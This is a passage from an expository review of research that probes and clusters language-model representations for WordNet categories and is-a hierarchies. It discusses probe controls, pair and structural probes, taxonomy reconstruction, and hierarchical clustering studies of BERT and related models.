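Control tasks remain standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation encodes a property or the probe merely has enough capacity to fit it. Current studies also tailor the control to the shortcut that most concerns the researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiment still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model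 and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Well-chosen examples can also keep a probe from relying on shortcuts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed seven language models for four abstract concepts in short texts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They had another language model write pairs of texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without it. They also trained probes on randomised labels and on vectors from randomised input. When they compressed the vectors before probing, probes with fewer than 80 weights kept good accuracy, even though one model's vectors have 4,096 numbers. A probe that small has little capacity to memorise thousands of examples. Pairing would also suit WordNet, where each animal could be matched with a non-animal noun of similar frequency.

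When a small linear probe passes such tests on new words, the representations contain a pattern that correlates with the category and extends beyond the training examples. This is a finding about the model, since random vectors would not allow it, but it holds only for the kinds of words and negative examples tested. The pattern could be the category itself or something that accompanies it, such as the topics in which animals come up. The result also doesn't establish whether the category shapes the representation space as a whole or is used by the model.

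A negative result is harder to interpret. The supersense for relations stayed at chance in Pythia-160M once the variants of each word were kept together, but a probe that learns from about nine words has little chance of finding a pattern even if one exists. The category may also have a curved boundary, which a linear probe may miss. Hewitt and Liang found a gap between simpler and nonlinear probes in a grammar task, where the best nonlinear probe identified the word on which another depends in 94.7 percent of cases and the best simpler probe did so in 91.0 percent. The information may also lie in another layer or at another token, or disappear when the researcher averages the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues' inequality shows that a probe's score gives a lower bound on the information in the representation but no upper bound, so a failed probe is compatible with any amount of it.

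## Probes for the is-a relation and the rebuilding of a taxonomy

Binary probes can show that a model's vectors separate mammals from other words and animals from other words, but not that mammals are a kind of animal. The animal probe would also accept nearly every word that a good mammal probe accepts, but this proves little about the model because the researcher put that nesting into the training labels. To test whether the vectors encode the order of WordNet's concepts, researchers train a probe on pairs of words. The probe takes the vectors of both words and predicts whether the second is a hypernym of the first. For example, "dog, animal" is a true pair and "animal, dog" is a false one. The probe must distinguish such pairs for concepts that were not in its training data.

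### A probe for pairs of concepts

Aspillaga and colleagues ran this test on nine models, several of them in both small and large versions. Their annotated definitions covered 34,371 synsets, with 230,215 is-a pairs among them. The pairs include both direct ones, such as poodle and dog, and indirect ones, such as poodle and animal.

They built the test items from triplets, each containing a synset A, one of its direct or indirect hypernyms B, and a synset C from an unrelated part of the hierarchy. For example, A might be "poodle", B "dog" and C "hammer". Each triplet gives six ordered pairs. Only (A, B) is true, while the reversed pair (B, A) and the four pairs that include C are false. In training, each true pair had five times the weight of a false one, so the two classes counted equally.

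The probe first projects each vector into a smaller space with a linear layer, which makes models with vectors of different lengths easier to compare. It then concatenates the two projected vectors and passes them through a network with one hidden layer of 384 units to output a probability. The hidden layer is needed because a linear probe cannot check whether two concatenated inputs match, a limit that also affected Jullien and colleagues' binary task.

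No concept appeared in both the training and the test data. When Aspillaga and colleagues replaced the models' vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, so it could not succeed without information from the model. They reported the main results as F1 scores, which combine two shares:

precision = true pairs accepted / all pairs accepted

recall = true pairs accepted / all true pairs

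F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With vectors from all layers, the F1 score was 0.77 for word2vec, 0.79 for GloVe and between 0.80 and 0.84 for BERT and similar contextual models. RoBERTa-base scored highest, and GPT-2 scored about the same as GloVe. Most of these scores have an uncertainty of about 0.01, which is too large to rank BERT, RoBERTa and similar models reliably but smaller than their lead over word2vec.

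Most models did worse on specific concepts than on general ones, and worse on distant pairs, such as chihuahua and entity, than on close pairs, such as chihuahua and dog. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that general concepts are easier because they appear more often and in more varied contexts.

Taxonomic groups, such as biological genera and families, were the hardest of the main categories. BERT's average F1 score was 0.48 for these groups and 0.85 for social groups. GPT-2 scored 0.30 on taxonomic groups, while word2vec and T5 (a Google model from 2019) both scored 0.69. After reading some of the sentences, Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the context misled the contextual models, because another concept would often have fitted in the same place.

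Some of the errors may come from WordNet, which classifies a genus as a kind of group. Texts about a genus are mostly about animals or plants, so a vector that reflects usage will look wrong. The choice of token could also matter, because Latin names are rare and tokenizers often split them, and the probe received only the vector of the first piece. GPT-2 computes that vector without using the rest of the name. This could help explain GPT-2's score, but not why T5 did so much better than BERT.

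### What a pair probe can learn instead of the order

Only one of the five false pairs in a triplet, the reversed pair (B, A), directly tests the order. Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether two concepts are related but ignores their order. It correctly accepts (A, B), wrongly accepts (B, A), and rejects the four pairs with C. If the false pairs together count as much as the true one, as they did in training, its precision is 0.83 (1/1.2), its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.91, which is higher than that of any model in the study. If all six pairs count equally, its F1 score is 0.67. A single overall score is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned the direction of the relation, and a separate score for reversed pairs would be more informative.

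Another shortcut uses only one of the two words. Some words, such as "animal", are hypernyms in many pairs, so a probe can do well by accepting any pair that ends in one of them. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) described this "prototypical hypernym" problem in earlier systems for detecting is-a pairs. The problem is closely tied to lexical leakage. If "dog, animal" is in the training data and "otter, animal" is in the test data, a probe can learn that "animal" is usually a correct answer and make no use of "otter".

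Keeping concepts apart prevents the probe from remembering individual words, but it may still learn what general words have in common, because the vector of a general word it has never seen may resemble those of other general words. Aspillaga and colleagues therefore balanced how often each concept appeared as the hypernym and as the hyponym "whenever possible", and concluded that the probe gained almost nothing from recognizing general words. This is probably too optimistic, because a concept at the bottom of the hierarchy has no hyponyms and so can never be the hypernym in a true pair, and the root can never be the hyponym.

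A probe that combined relatedness with generality would classify all six pairs of a typical triplet correctly, but it would misclassify some pairs that the triplets rarely include. For example, it would classify a poodle as a feline, because "feline" is related to "poodle" and is more general, since it covers all cats. The random vectors could not expose this strategy, because they carry no information about relatedness or generality.

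### From pair scores to a tree

A good pair probe does not directly provide a taxonomy. It should accept both dog and animal as hypernyms of poodle, but only dog belongs immediately above it in the tree. Aspillaga and colleagues therefore needed a measure of how close a hypernym is. Let h(u, v) be the probe's probability that u is a hypernym of v. Their simpler measure is

distance(u, v) = 1 − h(u, v)

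This works if the probe is more confident about close relations than about distant ones, as it was for all their models. Their other measure uses the rest of the hierarchy:

distance(u, v) = −h(u, v) × Σ_j [h(u, j) h(v, j) + h(j, u) h(j, v)]

The sum runs over all other concepts j. Its first product is large when u and v share a descendant, and its second is large when they share an ancestor. Concepts that are closer together on the same branch share more relatives.

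Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to dog as a hypernym of poodle, 0.9 to animal as a hypernym of dog, 0.8 to animal as a hypernym of poodle, and 0 to the reversed pairs. On the simpler measure, poodle is at distance 0.1 from dog and 0.2 from animal. On the other measure, dog and poodle share the ancestor animal, so their distance is −0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8), or about −0.65. Animal and poodle share no relatives among these three concepts, so their distance is 0. Both measures place poodle under dog rather than directly under animal.

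An algorithm then finds the minimum spanning arborescence. This is the set of links with the lowest total distance that gives every concept except the root exactly one parent and contains no loops. Aspillaga and colleagues chose the root whose tree had the highest total probability.

They tested the method on 46 concepts that the probe had not seen, chosen to include easily recognisable relations. They scored the trees by tree edit distance, the number of changes (usually inserting, deleting or relabelling concepts) needed to turn one tree into another. The table gives the average for the two distance measures and the F1 score for pairs. Where a model has several versions, the table shows the large one.

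| Model | F1 score for pairs | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.77 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.79 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 55 |
| T5 | 0.81 | 56 |
| ELMo | 0.83 | 53 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 55 |
| XLNet | 0.82 | 50 |
| ALBERT | 0.82 | 51 |

BERT's tree was the closest to WordNet's, although its pair score was no better than RoBERTa's. On inspection, the trees had the main categories but got the finer relations wrong. The test used only one set of 46 hand-picked concepts, so a difference of a few edits between models could easily be due to which concepts were picked.

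A distance of 49 is also large for a tree of this size, at more than one edit per concept. The algorithm always returns a tree, even from meaningless scores, so only the match with WordNet is evidence about the model. A useful baseline for that match is a flat tree that attaches the other 45 concepts directly to the correct root. If the order of siblings doesn't matter, each intermediate concept can be corrected with two edits, one to delete it and one to insert it above its children. If 20 of the 46 concepts were intermediate, the flat tree would be at most 40 edits from WordNet, closer than BERT's tree. The distances are therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how much of the taxonomy any of them contains.

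### Why good pair scores can give bad trees

After weighting, the pair test has about as many true pairs as false ones, but a taxonomy has far more false pairs than true ones. For example, 46 concepts form 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs. Suppose 200 of them are true, and a probe accepts 80 percent of the true pairs and 10 percent of the false ones. It accepts 160 true pairs and 187 false ones, so only 46 percent of the pairs it accepts are true. On a test with equal numbers of true and false pairs, the same probe would have a precision of 89 percent and an F1 score of 0.84, the same F1 score as RoBERTa-base.

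For the average concept, this probe would accept about 3.5 correct ancestors and 4.1 incorrect ones. The arborescence algorithm can remove some false links, because it compares candidate parents and keeps only one. But a wrong choice near the top of the tree can displace a whole branch. Aspillaga and colleagues warn that false pairs are much more common in a real reconstruction than in their pair test, and that small errors can spread to the links below.

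The problem gets worse as the taxonomy grows, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of concepts. WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets form about 6.7 billion ordered pairs. If each synset had ten ancestors, about 820,000 of those pairs would be true, and a probe with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would also accept more than 670 million false ones. Rebuilding all of WordNet from pair scores would require a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower.

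### Why another probe of BERT came close to failing

The accuracy of a hypernymy probe in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) fell below 0.60 when both words were new to the probe, according to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). At first sight this conflicts with the F1 score of 0.82 for BERT, since the test words were absent from training in both studies.

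Ravichander and colleagues used nine hypernyms: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. They took the hyponyms from WordNet and kept only nouns with a single sense. Each word came with a sentence from Wikipedia. For the false pairs, they replaced the correct hypernym with another from the same broad group of animals, plants or objects, so a bird might be paired with "fish" but not with "tool". The probe had a hidden layer of 300 units and took as input the two vectors, their difference and their elementwise product.

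The probe on BERT's vectors was 92.81 percent accurate when the hypernyms had appeared in training but the hyponyms had not. (Cao and colleagues describe this condition incorrectly, with the hypernym as the new word.) When neither word had appeared, accuracy was 58.48 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. A probe on the best static vectors did about as well in this harder condition, at 58.15 percent. The tests were small, with 112 to 232 pairs in each of the harder condition's three rounds.

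A probe can reach the higher score without learning the is-a relation. If "bird" was in the training data, the probe can learn which region of the space holds birds and check whether a new word falls there, which is the same task a binary membership probe performs. For hypernyms that were not in the training data, the probe has to find something common to all is-a pairs. The prototypical-hypernym shortcut cannot explain either result, because probes that received only BERT's vector for the hypernym scored about 48 percent.

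Three differences could explain why BERT did better in the study by Aspillaga and colleagues:

- Their false pairs were easier. A probe can reject "poodle, hammer" because the two concepts are unrelated, but "robin" is related to both "bird" and "fish".
- Their training data contained tens of thousands of concepts, while the probe of Ravichander and colleagues could learn from at most eight hypernyms if it was to be tested on others.
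- Their sentences were definitions, which often place a noun next to its hypernym, whereas sentences from Wikipedia usually do not.

The false pairs are probably the most important difference. Ravichander and colleagues found that 79.4 percent of the probes' errors came from accepting false pairs, as one would expect if the probes relied mainly on relatedness. But nobody changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause, because Ravichander and colleagues removed ambiguous words, which should have made their test easier.

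They also tested BERT without a probe, by having it fill in the blank in sentences such as "A robin is a ___". For 576 nouns, they compared the probabilities BERT gave to the nine category names. The correct name had the highest probability in 67.5 percent of the singular sentences but only 44.1 percent of the plural ones, and BERT was right on both for 36.6 percent of the nouns. For example, it chose "vehicle" for "car" but "trees" for "cars". If BERT applied one general rule about cars and vehicles, its answers should not depend so heavily on whether the noun is singular or plural.

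### Newer models and the direction of the relation

Cao and colleagues designed a stricter test for three newer models: ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT; LLaDA, which produces text by filling in masked tokens; and Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts the next token. Their probe had to choose among six relations, including hypernymy, hyponymy and synonymy, or classify the pair as unrelated. It computes a score for each relation r:

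score_r = x · W_r y

Here x and y are the vectors of the two words, and W_r is a matrix that the probe learns. The probe is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. It multiplies the vectors, so it can test how they match. Swapping the words can change the score because W_r need not be symmetric.

They took the words from a corpus with hand-labelled senses, used different words for training and testing, and paired only words from different sentences. They trained the probe only on direct is-a pairs, such as robin and bird, so that it could not learn indirect ones, such as robin and animal, from examples. As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted the resulting score.

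Llama had the best results, with an F1 score for hypernymy of 0.49, or 0.25 after subtracting the control. ModernBERT's corrected score was 0.23. The probe classified only a quarter of Llama's hypernym pairs correctly in both orders. Its performance on indirect pairs also fell as the distance grew, and at nine steps it was worse than the control. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing among seven labels is harder than answering yes or no. They also come from the last layer, which may not be the best one to probe. Even so, they are only weak evidence that the is-a relation has the same form throughout the vector space.

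The direction is easier to recover when the two words are in the same sentence. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested a linear probe on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 with sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog", then reversed the words so that the correct label was the opposite. For hypernymy, accuracy fell by only 0.07 to 0.09. A probe that detected only that the words were related would have given the same label in both orders and failed on one of them. But here the model processed both words together, so the comparison may take place inside the model. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the probe had to compare two vectors that the model had computed separately.

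### Probes for depth and distance

Instead of classifying pairs, a structural probe tries to reproduce the shape of the tree. Hewitt and Manning introduced the method in 2019 for the grammatical structure of sentences, and Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied it to WordNet. The probe learns a matrix B that transforms the vectors so that their geometry matches the tree:

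predicted distance between words i and j = ‖B(x_i − x_j)‖²

predicted depth of word i = ‖B x_i‖²

Training adjusts B, separately for each task, to reduce the gap between these predictions and the number of links in WordNet. The distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reveal which of two words is the hypernym. Depth can supply the missing information. In a tree, u is an ancestor of v exactly when

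distance(u, v) = depth(v) − depth(u), with u and v different

If animal is at depth 6, dog is at depth 8, and they are two links apart, animal must be above dog. Two siblings are also two links apart, but they are at the same depth. Accurate predictions of depth and distance would therefore be enough to rebuild the hierarchy.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also separated B into a rotation, which preserves all lengths, and a scaling of each rotated dimension. They measured how many dimensions the probe used by counting the scaling factors that were not close to zero. For BERT-large, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.88 for depth and 0.80 for distance. The probe used 19 of the 1,024 dimensions for depth and 263 for distance. In most layers, the dimensions for WordNet structure were separate from those for grammatical structure. When they trained the probe to fit random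 trees, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.22, even on the training data.

These correlations are strong, but the test is easier than it looks. It compared only words from the same sentence, and although the training and test sentences were separate, the same words could appear in both. "Dog" has the same depth in WordNet wherever it appears, so a probe could partly succeed by memorizing the depths of common words. A word's place in the random trees probably changes from sentence to sentence, which would make them a poor check for memorization. A better check would give each word the same random depth in every sentence, as in a control task.

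Part of speech is another possible shortcut. The depth task included both nouns and verbs, and WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchy. A probe that only distinguished nouns from verbs would therefore rank many of the words in a sentence in roughly the right order. Part of speech cannot explain the distance result, because Limisiewicz and Mareček compared nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs. They also looked up each word by its dictionary form, so they did not test whether BERT's vectors place the two senses of "board" in different parts of the tree.

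### Are parents closer than siblings?

A trained probe can find a tree in a small part of the space even if the ordinary distances between vectors do not follow it. Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, tested those distances without training a probe. They took small WordNet trees and compared each concept's distance to its parent, its grandparent, a sibling, and a far relative with the same grandparent but a different parent. They represented each concept by its name and definition, averaged the model's vectors over all tokens, and measured distance by the angle between the averages.

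The table shows how often each inequality held, in percent. Chance is 50. The version of MPNet used here was trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings. fastText is a static model that builds word vectors from pieces of words.

| Which relative should be closer | BERT | RoBERTa-large | MPNet | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, not grandparent | 75.8 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 79.7 |
| Parent, not sibling | 37.9 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
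| Parent, not far relative | 71.8 | 71.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| Grandparent, not sibling | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 24.1 |
| Grandparent, not far relative | 43.0 | 40.1 | 65.9 | 48.5 |
| Sibling, not far relative | 74.5 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 78.2 |

BERT's vectors put a concept closer to its sibling than to its parent in 62 percent of cases. Ordinary usage follows the same pattern, since "spoon" and "fork" can fill the same place in more sentences than "spoon" and "cutlery" can. The low scores for comparing grandparents with siblings are less of a failure, because both are two links from the concept in the tree, which gives no reason to expect either to be closer. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues chose the grandparent as the closer one by convention and left this comparison out of their later training.

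Overall, distances in BERT reflect groups of similar concepts better than they reflect the vertical order of the hierarchy. This matters for clustering, which relies on distances. An algorithm may group spoons with forks and still have no suitable place for the word "cutlery", which WordNet treats as a node above them.

The study also shows that the ability to predict hypernyms is only loosely connected to these distances. A RoBERTa-large that other researchers had trained to predict hypernyms satisfied the six inequalities in 37.7 percent of cases on average, compared with 53.3 percent for the original RoBERTa-large.

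Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues trained models to satisfy the inequalities by pulling each concept toward its closer relative and away from the more distant one. BERT-large's average rose from 57.8 to 70.3 percent. The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. After further training on taxonomy reconstruction, BERT-large's F1 score for the links was 23.3 percent, against 22.9 percent without the hierarchy training. RoBERTa-large's score fell slightly, while MPNet's rose from 15.1 to 32.3 percent. Without the hierarchy training, BERT-large recovered 48 percent of the true links, but because of the base-rate problem, only 15.5 percent of the links it proposed were correct.

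### Is the is-a relation linear?

Aspillaga and colleagues used a nonlinear probe because linear tests like Hewitt and Manning's had not recovered WordNet's structure. They took this to indicate that the models encode grammar, but not semantic information, in linear subspaces. The inference was too strong even in 2021, since a failed probe is weak evidence that the structure is absent. Limisiewicz and Mareček had already used a linear transformation of the same kind to obtain high correlations from BERT-large.

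Both results can be right because they come from different tests. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared words within a sentence and allowed the same words in training and testing, while Aspillaga and colleagues tried to recover relations between concepts across the hierarchy. A transformation that fits words seen in training may not work for new ones.

"Linear" can also mean different things. A category can have a linear boundary, as the binary probes for supersenses suggest, even if no linear rule applies to pairs of words. A linear classifier on two concatenated vectors cannot compare the words, so it will usually fail whatever the model encodes. A structural probe transforms the vectors linearly but then squares the result, and a bilinear probe multiplies two vectors. Neither needs a hidden layer, but both can detect relations that a plain linear classifier would miss.

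Later work supports some linear structure in the is-a relation, but not one simple rule that would take any concept in WordNet to its hypernym. In the test with reversed pairs, a linear probe recovered the direction of hypernymy fairly well, although from words in the same sentence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) models the step from child to parent with a separate linear map for each level of the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues found a corrected F1 score of 0.25 for Llama, which suggests that a single bilinear rule captures only part of the relation when the words are new and come from different sentences.

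## Hierarchical clustering of word representations

The probes described so far all learned from WordNet's labels, whereas a clustering algorithm uses only the vectors. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering merges groups of vectors two at a time, which builds a tree that can be compared with WordNet's hierarchy.

### Ward's method

The algorithm needs a rule for choosing the next merge. The main studies of language models use Ward's criterion, which measures how much a merge would increase the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their groups. For groups A and B, containing |A| and |B| vectors, the increase is

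cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖mean of A − mean of B‖²

The procedure is:

1. Put every vector in its own group.
2. Compute the cost of merging each pair of groups.
3. Merge the pair with the lowest cost and record that cost.
4. Compute the costs for the new group and return to step 3, until K groups remain. The researcher chooses K, and K = 1 gives the whole tree.

Suppose a model represents each word by a single number, with dog at 0, cat at 1, hammer at 6 and saw at 8.

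| Merge | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| dog with cat | 1/2 × (0 − 1)² | 0.5 |
| hammer with saw | 1/2 × (6 − 8)² | 2 |
| {dog, cat} with {hammer, saw} | 4/4 × (0.5 − 7)² | 42.25 |

After two merges, the animals are in one group and the tools in the other. The jump in linkage value from 2 to 42.25 suggests that two is a sensible number of groups.

The factor in front of the squared distance grows with the size of the groups. It is 1/2 for two single words and 50 for two groups of 100, so at the same distance the second merge increases the within-group sum of squares a hundred times as much. Ward's method therefore tends to produce compact groups and to absorb small ones early. It also never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

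The resulting tree differs from WordNet's in two ways. Every merge joins exactly two groups, while a synset can have any number of hyponyms. Words also appear only at the ends of the branches, so a general word such as "animal" can't sit above "dog" and "cat". Researchers therefore compare the groups' members with human categories and ignore which word belongs at each branching point.

### Why clustering can miss what a probe finds

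Suppose the model also records capitalisation in a second number, which is 0 for a lower-case word and 10 for a capitalised one. The four words are "dog" at (0, 0), "Cat" at (1, 10), "hammer" at (6, 0) and "Saw" at (8, 10). Merging the two animals now increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 1/2 × (1² + 10²), or 50.5, while merging "dog" with "hammer" increases it by 1/2 × 6², or 18. The algorithm therefore merges "dog" with "hammer" first, then "Cat" with "Saw" for an increase of 24.5, and finally the two pairs for an increase of 102.25. The tree divides the words by capitalisation, and none of its groups contains just the two animals.

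The first number has not changed, so a linear probe can still separate animals from tools perfectly. The weights (1, 0) and b = −3.5 give both animals a negative score and both tools a positive score. The probe can give capitalisation a weight of zero because it learns from labels. Ward's criterion treats every direction alike, so the property that produces the largest distances determines the tree, even when a probe can read other properties from the same vectors.

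The tree also depends on the scale of the numbers. If capital letters had a value of 1 instead of 10, the original groups would return, but at a value of 6 they would already be lost. Whitening, which Nava and Wyart applied to Gemma's unembedding, changes these scales and can therefore change the tree. Without labels or some other outside standard, there is no way to tell which scale is right.

Further training can change which property dominates the clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares clusters of BERT's vectors before and after the model was trained further on specific tasks. In the original model, at most 23 percent of the clusters in any layer consisted almost entirely of words with the same part of speech. After training on part-of-speech tagging, the figure was close to 84 percent in the upper layers.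 After training on judging sentiment, it fell below 5 percent in the last layers. A probe might still have been able to read part of speech from those layers, so the fall doesn't prove that the model had lost the information.

### What people saw in BERT's clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used Ward's method to look for concepts that nobody had defined in advance. They took 250,000 sentences, with about 5 million tokens, from news articles. They dropped words that occurred more than ten times or only once, along with grammatical words such as "the", which left about 210,000 tokens. When BERT's tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. They then grouped each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters, with an average of about 210 tokens per cluster.

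Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, together with the sentences in which the words occurred. They judged 243 of them (87.1 percent) meaningful. For 187 clusters, they also saw the sibling, the cluster that the tree joins to it. They judged 142 of these pairs (75.9 percent) meaningful as a single group. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used for percentages, and its sibling decimal numbers used for amounts of money.

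The sibling result is more useful for testing hierarchy because it shows that at least some merges produce sensible broader groups. But it covers only one merge above the 1,000 clusters, and the annotators could accept a group for any shared property, including a suffix, a hyphen or a position at the start of a sentence. People are good at finding something in common among a few dozen words, so a comparison with randomly assembled clusters and randomly chosen pairs would have shown how much of the 87.1 and 75.9 percent was due to BERT.

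The annotators agreed fairly well, with kappa values of 0.61 for single clusters and 0.64 for pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values compare each annotator with the final answer, which the annotators' own judgments helped determine, so they probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another. Of the 174 labels the annotators produced, 152 concern meaning, partly because they were instructed to consider meaning before other properties when naming a cluster.

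Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing human categories. They counted a match when at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens belonged to the same category.

| Human categories | Matching clusters, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" or "month" | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical tags (CCG) | 87 |
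| Phrase types | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 |
| Psychological word lists (LIWC) | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

Only 3.9 percent of the clusters matched WordNet, compared with 23 percent for capitalisation. This resembles the example with "dog" and "hammer", but most of the capitalised clusters are probably groups of names that also share a meaning. For instance, BERT had separate clusters for football players and for people and places from particular countries. An annotator can easily recognise such groups, but WordNet lists few ordinary surnames or athletes. The low WordNet figure is therefore compatible with the high figure for meaningful clusters. It is also compatible with the results of He and colleagues, who used probes to recover nearly all of WordNet's supersenses from Pythia's unembedding.

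Some clusters matched no WordNet category because they combined words from different categories. One mixed words for foods and plants, which overlap because people eat many plants. BERT also separated land, sea and flying animals. A cluster of sea animals would count as a match if WordNet's category were "animal", but it would not follow the taxonomy below that level, which groups whales with dogs, as mammals, rather than with cod.

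### The same test on seven models

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) automated the comparison with a procedure called ConceptX. They applied it to every layer of seven models: two versions of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, its multilingual counterpart XLM-R, ALBERT and XLNet. They again formed 1,000 clusters per layer, which they called encoded concepts, and used a threshold of 90 percent.

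The share of clusters that matched at least one human category ranged from 43.6 percent for XLNet to 72.4 percent for XLM-R. The cased version of BERT, which Dalvi and colleagues had studied, reached 47.2 percent. These totals combine very different kinds of category. XLM-R's multilingual tokenizer splits words into small pieces, and many of the model's clusters group words that share a sequence of letters. XLM-R's high total is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are closer to human ones than XLNet's are.

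WordNet's categories matched between 11 and 21 percent of the clusters, depending on the model. These matches were most common in the lower layers and declined toward the top. In most models, matches with parts of speech and other grammatical categories rose from the lower layers and peaked around layers 8 to 10 of 12.

Many of the unmatched clusters combined several human categories. One contained country names and the adjectives derived from them, and another contained several forms of verbs with related meanings. When Sajjad and colleagues merged the grammatical and semantic tags into broader ones, BERT's overall match rate rose from 47.2 to 61.5 percent, although the clusters stayed the same. The match rate therefore depends heavily on how finely the human categories divide the words.

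### What counts as a WordNet match

Neither study tested the is-a hierarchy. The WordNet labels in ConceptX are supersenses. Sajjad and colleagues list 26 for nouns, two for adjectives and one for adverbs, and one of their example clusters also has a verb label. The examples from Dalvi and colleagues, such as "noun:food" and "noun:person", are of the same kind. A cluster of dogs, a cluster of fish and a random mixture of animals would all match the same label. The results are therefore evidence about whether broad categories organise the space, but leave open whether the relations below those categories follow WordNet's tree.

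The two papers also describe the 90 percent threshold differently. Dalvi and colleagues divide the overlap between a cluster and a human category by the number of words in the cluster, while the formula printed by Sajjad and colleagues divides it by J, the number of words in the category. If 19 of a cluster's 20 words are animals and the data contains 500 animals, the overlap is 95 percent of the cluster, which passes the threshold, but only 3.8 percent of the category, which does not.

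The formula is almost certainly a mistake. In their appendices, Sajjad and colleagues explain matches by the share of the cluster's words that belong to the category, and their results would hardly be possible if they had used the printed formula. They had about 25,000 different words in ten contexts each, so an average cluster held about 250 tokens, too few to include 90 percent of the words in a category as large as "artifact" or "singular noun". Later papers that use the method, including Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani's *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2024), print a formula that divides by the size of the cluster.

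A smaller remaining difference is that ConceptX defines a cluster as a set of distinct words, while Dalvi and colleagues count tokens. Counting tokens can produce a match where counting words would not. For example, if nine animal names occur ten times each in a cluster and ten other words occur once each, 90 percent of the tokens are animal names but only 47 percent of the distinct words are.

Dividing by the cluster's size measures how pure the cluster is but not how much of the category it contains, so a category scattered over fifty small clusters can produce fifty matches. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming languages. After they trained the model CodeBERT to recognise a program's language, 295 of its 350 clusters matched a syntactic tag at the 90 percent threshold, but these matches covered only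 12.7 percent of the available tags.

Very small clusters also match human-defined categories easily. Sajjad and colleagues mention a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which would count as a match for the adjective category. A raw match rate doesn't correct for such chance matches, which is one reason to prefer chance-corrected scores.

### Why the two WordNet figures differ

The 3.9 percent that Dalvi and colleagues found for BERT is not directly comparable to the 11 to 21 percent in ConceptX, because the first figure comes from the final layer alone and the others are averages over all layers. WordNet matches decline toward the top layers in both studies, so the final layer should score below the average.

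Dalvi and colleagues also used rarer words. They discarded words that occurred more than ten times in their sample, whereas Sajjad and colleagues discarded words that occurred fewer than ten times. The rarer words include many proper nouns, which have fewer useful labels in WordNet. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their test with words that occurred two to ten times and found similar patterns across layers. They attributed a slight difference in the WordNet results to the larger number of proper nouns.

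The other categories fit this explanation. Dalvi and colleagues reported a 30 percent match between BERT's final layer and parts of speech, but BERT's average in ConceptX was 13 percent. For capitalisation, the final layer's match was 23 percent, while the averages in ConceptX were between 7 and 11 percent. A general difference in strictness would have moved all the figures in the same direction. The choice of model can't explain the gap either, because capitalised BERT was one of the better matches for WordNet in ConceptX. But neither study varied the layer and the vocabulary separately for the WordNet score, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the gap.

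The decline in the upper layers may reflect how the words were labelled rather than a loss of word meaning in BERT. Both studies looked words up in WordNet without considering the sentence, so "board" has the same label in all its senses. This suits the lowest layer, whose vectors hardly depend on context. Higher layers may correctly separate the senses, which can lower the score. Sajjad and colleagues give a similar explanation. Labelling the words by sense would show how much of the decline comes from the lookup.

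### Choices that shape the clusters

The number of clusters affects the match rate. Every labelled word would match if each word had its own cluster, and nothing would match if all the words shared one. Sajjad and colleagues tried two common ways of choosing the number. The elbow method uses the point after which extra clusters barely reduce the squared distances, but their curve had no such point. The silhouette score compares each vector's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. By this measure the best number was ten, which was too few to be useful.

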